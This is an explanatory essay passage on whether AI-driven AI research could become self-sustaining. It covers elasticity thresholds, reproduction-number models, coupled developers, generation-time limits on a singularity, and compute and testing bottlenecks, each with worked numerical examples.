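The growth rate of efficiency is *P*/*A*. When *A* rises by 1 per cent, *P* rises by *E* per cent, so this rate rises only if *E* is greater than 1. If *E* stays constant, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−*E*) times as long as the one before. The table shows doubling times in months when the first doubling takes a year.

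| *E* | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that *e*₁ is well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more research. An AI loop would have to make up the difference through *e*₂*e*₃. Even full automation of research doesn't guarantee this, contrary to Good's "unquestionably", because good ideas may get harder to find faster than the models get better at finding them.

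### How strong is the loop now?

Nobody has measured all of these elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues therefore rearrange the condition into three factors that they can estimate or compare with evidence:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of methods on capability > 1.

The first factor is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. By their rough estimates, efficiency and inputs have both been tripling every year, so the ratio is 1. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A 1 per cent improvement in methods adds about 0.065 points, which makes the third factor 6.5.

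The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a longer period. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, the evidence did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9 per cent per point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, partly because labour is only one input to research.

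But the estimate is an average, and it could hide a recent change. If productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points and then to 4 times its original level over the last six, the gain per point would have increased from 4 per cent to 18 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect has probably been growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

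The threshold also depends on how fast methods improve, which is disputed. The next table applies the same formula to four of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, keeping their assumption that research inputs triple each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What it covers | Productivity gain required per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the largest scale | 18% |
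| 3-fold | Pretraining (the figure they use) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 7% |

With the last estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough to reach the threshold. The calibration is therefore useful for organising the evidence, but it only weakly supports the claim that the loop is still below the threshold.

Even a loop below the threshold can speed up progress a lot. On Cunningham and colleagues' main figures, the loop's strength is about 0.56, so each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain 0.56 times as large, then one 0.56² times as large, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original gain. Progress in methods could therefore be more than twice as fast as without the loop, but it would still slow down if outside inputs stopped growing. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving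 twice as fast as before is compatible with this kind of feedback.

### Revenue that buys compute

The calculation so far assumes fixed compute. In practice, developers earn more money from better models and spend some of it on chips, and the added compute makes the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to the condition, along with similar loops in which developers spend money on data or on compute for experiments. Together, the loops can pass the threshold even when none is strong enough to do so alone.

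If the research loop contributes 0.56, the other loops would have to contribute 0.44 to bring the total to 1. If the money bought only training chips, each ECI point would have to raise revenue by about 7 per cent, because capability responds to compute with the same elasticity of 6.5. Nobody has isolated the effect of capability on revenue. Epoch AI estimates that developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year, which makes 7 per cent seem modest, but that growth has other causes too, such as customers gradually adopting models that already exist.

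The supply of chips and electricity also limits this loop. A successful developer can outbid its rivals, but developers as a group can expand only as fast as factories produce chips and power stations supply electricity. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the research loop for reasons like these.

In the seven-reaction pipeline, by contrast, compute stays in the food set however much revenue the models earn. The RAF test depends on what the loop can produce, while the elasticity condition counts every way that better models speed up progress, including through customers and chip makers. A developer could therefore have strong feedback through an input it buys from other companies.

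### Burtsev's reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar threshold by tracking whether a small lead grows. Suppose a developer's models are slightly better than they would otherwise have been. Better models make research more productive, but the developer has also used up some of the easier discoveries, which makes further research harder. The lead grows if the gain in productivity outweighs the added difficulty.

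Burtsev combines the two effects in a reproduction number,

*R* = χ*a*/σ.

Here *a* is the gain in research productivity that better models could bring without bottlenecks, χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. If *a* = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, then *R* is 0.75 and the lead fades. If faster testing raises χ to 0.8, *R* becomes 1.2 and the lead grows from one generation of models to the next.

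In the simplest version of the model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips doesn't change *R*, because it speeds up the gains from better models and the exhaustion of easy discoveries equally. Rapid progress is therefore not good evidence that *R* is above 1, and when *R* rises above 1, the change may at first look like ordinary progress.

As a research approach nears its limit, σ rises without bound and *R* falls towards zero, which would end one of Hanson's storms. A new approach could start another.

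Burtsev illustrates this with scenarios in which capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current approach. A level of 0.5 stands for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad human-level ability, and 0.8 stands for superintelligence:

| Feedback | Highest *R* | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Weak | Below 1 | 21 | 74 |
| Moderate | Slightly above 1 | 13 | 25 |
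| Very strong | Well above 1 | 4.5 | 5 |

Burtsev set the 24 years to match surveys of experts and chose the other values to compare mechanisms, so these numbers are not forecasts. The second row shows that feedback too weak to sustain itself can still save decades. The last row shows that the time between the two levels could shrink from 72 years to less than six months.

Burtsev calls χ "operational closure", which is easy to confuse with catalytic closure. χ is a fraction between 0 and 1, while catalytic closure is a yes-or-no condition. χ could be near 1 at a company that depends completely on people, if its staff quickly check and adopt the models' best ideas. It could also be near 0 in a pipeline with no people, if most of the pipeline's ideas failed their tests.

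### Two developers that amplify each other

Developers learn from one another's papers and software and hire one another's staff. Burtsev accounts for this with a matrix, a table of numbers that shows how much each developer's lead contributes to its own next lead and to everyone else's. The whole group also has a reproduction number, the factor by which leads eventually grow or shrink each cycle, which equals the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

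An invented example with two developers is

[[0.6, 0.5], [0.5, 0.6]].

A one-unit lead at either developer produces 0.6 units at that developer and 0.5 units at the other in the next cycle. Each developer alone has a reproduction number of 0.6, so its leads would fade. The table shows what happens to a lead that begins at developer 1.

| Cycle | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Total | Developer 1 with no links |
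|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.22 |

The total grows by 10 per cent in every cycle, because the largest eigenvalue is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. A regulator who examined each company separately would find that its own feedback was below 1 and could miss the growth.

This resembles collective autocatalysis because the two developers, like Kauffman's A and B, achieve together what neither can alone. But Kauffman asks only whether the links form a cycle, while the answer to Burtsev's question also depends on how strong the links are.

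Steel and Hordijk make the difference exact for networks in which every reactant is food. They build a matrix with a 1 wherever one reaction's product catalyses another reaction or a reaction has a catalyst in the food, and a 0 everywhere else. They prove that the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is 0 if the network has no RAF set and at least 1 if it has one.

Suppose two steps of a pipeline catalyse each other, but each passes on only 30 per cent of a gain. If the matrix records only whether one step catalyses another, using ones and zeros, it is [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. Its largest eigenvalue is 1, so the steps form a RAF set. With the real strengths, the matrix is [[0, 0.3], [0.3, 0]], whose largest eigenvalue is 0.3, and 9 per cent of the gain remains after one trip around the loop.

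### The time needed to build a successor

A better model can't help with research until the developer has built, tested and deployed it. Burtsev calls this delay τ. However fast the research itself becomes, a lead can't grow at a continuous rate of more than

ln *R* / τ.

If *R* is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the limit is 0.405/0.5, or about 0.8 a year. The lead can then grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, because there is time for two cycles and each multiplies the lead by 1.5. Cutting the delay to three months would allow four cycles and a fivefold increase. Extra researchers would help only if they raised *R*, shortened the delay or brought growth closer to the limit.

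Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in 1942, where each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled in strength only every two minutes because atoms released a small share of the neutrons late. With the same multiplication factor, it would have doubled every tenth of a second if all the neutrons had come out immediately.

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the delay to challenge the prediction of a singularity, in which efficiency grows without limit in a finite time. With a constant *E* of 1.2, the doubling times in the earlier table shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Models that predict a singularity assume that every improvement feeds back instantly.

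Ord replaces instant feedback with separate trips around the loop and calls the length of each trip the generation time. A singularity then requires both of the following:

1. The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.
2. Capability grows without limit over those infinitely many generations.

If every generation takes six months, only 20 fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite in that time, however large the steps are. The same is true if generation times shrink but never fall below some minimum. Even if they shrink steadily towards zero, their total may still grow without limit, as it does for 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4...). But if the first generation takes 12 months and each one after it takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years.

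Whether a singularity occurs depends much more on how quickly generation times shrink than on the size of the improvements. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, even a fixed improvement of one point per generation produces a singularity after two years. No rate of improvement per generation can produce one if every generation takes at least a month.

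Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Designing a better method of pretraining takes months, and developing a new kind of chip-making machine takes decades. Developers can rewrite the software around a model much faster, but that alone would soon stop helping. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI replaced slower human work, then settle into a fast but steady exponential, and finally level off.

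This doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, whose definition of self-sustaining acceleration requires only a rising growth rate. If the total elasticity they measure is above 1 today, that is some evidence of an explosion, but whether a singularity follows depends on the entire future path. Ord also stresses that progress doesn't need a singularity to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, the world would have one year to adjust to a decade of change.

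The choice of measure can also create an apparent singularity. If a system's error rate falls to zero, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, even though the system has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task. METR's time horizon could similarly become infinite, in principle, while the model still lacked abilities that the tasks don't test.

### Bottlenecks and losses

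A loop strong enough to accelerate may weaken as it runs, and the most discussed reason is a shortage of compute. If researchers need larger experiments to test each new idea, a thousand extra AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well labour can replace compute in experiments was inconclusive.

Better methods may also need more training compute to show their full value. By one estimate, pretraining improves 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version of this idea, capability equals training compute *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is the quality of the methods. If *T* is fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing.

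However, developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to keep building larger ones. If compute stopped growing, they would have much more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size, and the pattern in past data might no longer hold.

More direct evidence that AI agents run out of ideas comes from METR, which tested them on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The human contributors' labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. An agent found its first gains much more cheaply, but made almost no further gains after spending a few thousand dollars. This is consistent with agents quickly finding the easiest improvements, though the published cost curve comes from a single run.

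AI is also likely to speed up some parts of model development much more than others. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the easily improved parts stop mattering and the others hold it back.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a broader case against rapid acceleration. He accepts that AI has made AI research much easier in many ways and that self-improvement is real, but he denies that this leads to a "fast takeoff", meaning a sudden rise to far greater capability.

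Losses would have to be large to support that conclusion. If a gain must pass through five steps, from idea to deployed model, and each step keeps 80 per cent of it, only 33 per cent survives. In Burtsev's formula, χ is then 0.33, so the models' potential contribution to research would have to be more than three times the rate at which research gets harder. This is demanding, but a loop with losses can meet it. Better testing tools could reduce the losses, and models already write many of those tools.

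Before the latest results, forecasters thought a large acceleration was possible. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and better methods, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

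The two sides are partly answering different questions. Arguments about bottlenecks are strongest when compute is fixed, but the world's AI compute is still growing quickly. Developers could therefore see several years of faster progress even if the research loop would die out without that growth. Limits on electricity, investment or public tolerance would then matter more. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

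### A closed loop can stall and an open one can accelerate

Two hypothetical pipelines each have a constant supply of compute. In the first, models do everything, including drawing up research plans, so the pipeline passes the people-removed test. But each discovery makes the next much harder to find, and the total elasticity is only 0.5. Algorithmic efficiency doubles in the first year, but the fourth doubling takes almost three years, even though the loop keeps making new models.

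In the second pipeline, only people can draw up research plans, so it fails the people-removed test. But the models are so good at carrying out the plans that the total elasticity is 1.2 even with no increase in staff, and the fourth doubling takes only eight months.

The second pipeline's dependence on people could limit it later. If people need two weeks to plan each generation, the generation time cannot fall below two weeks, which rules out Ord's singularity. A two-week minimum would still allow up to 26 generations a year. If each new model takes three months to train, training is a much tighter limit, and automating the planning would save at most two weeks per generation.
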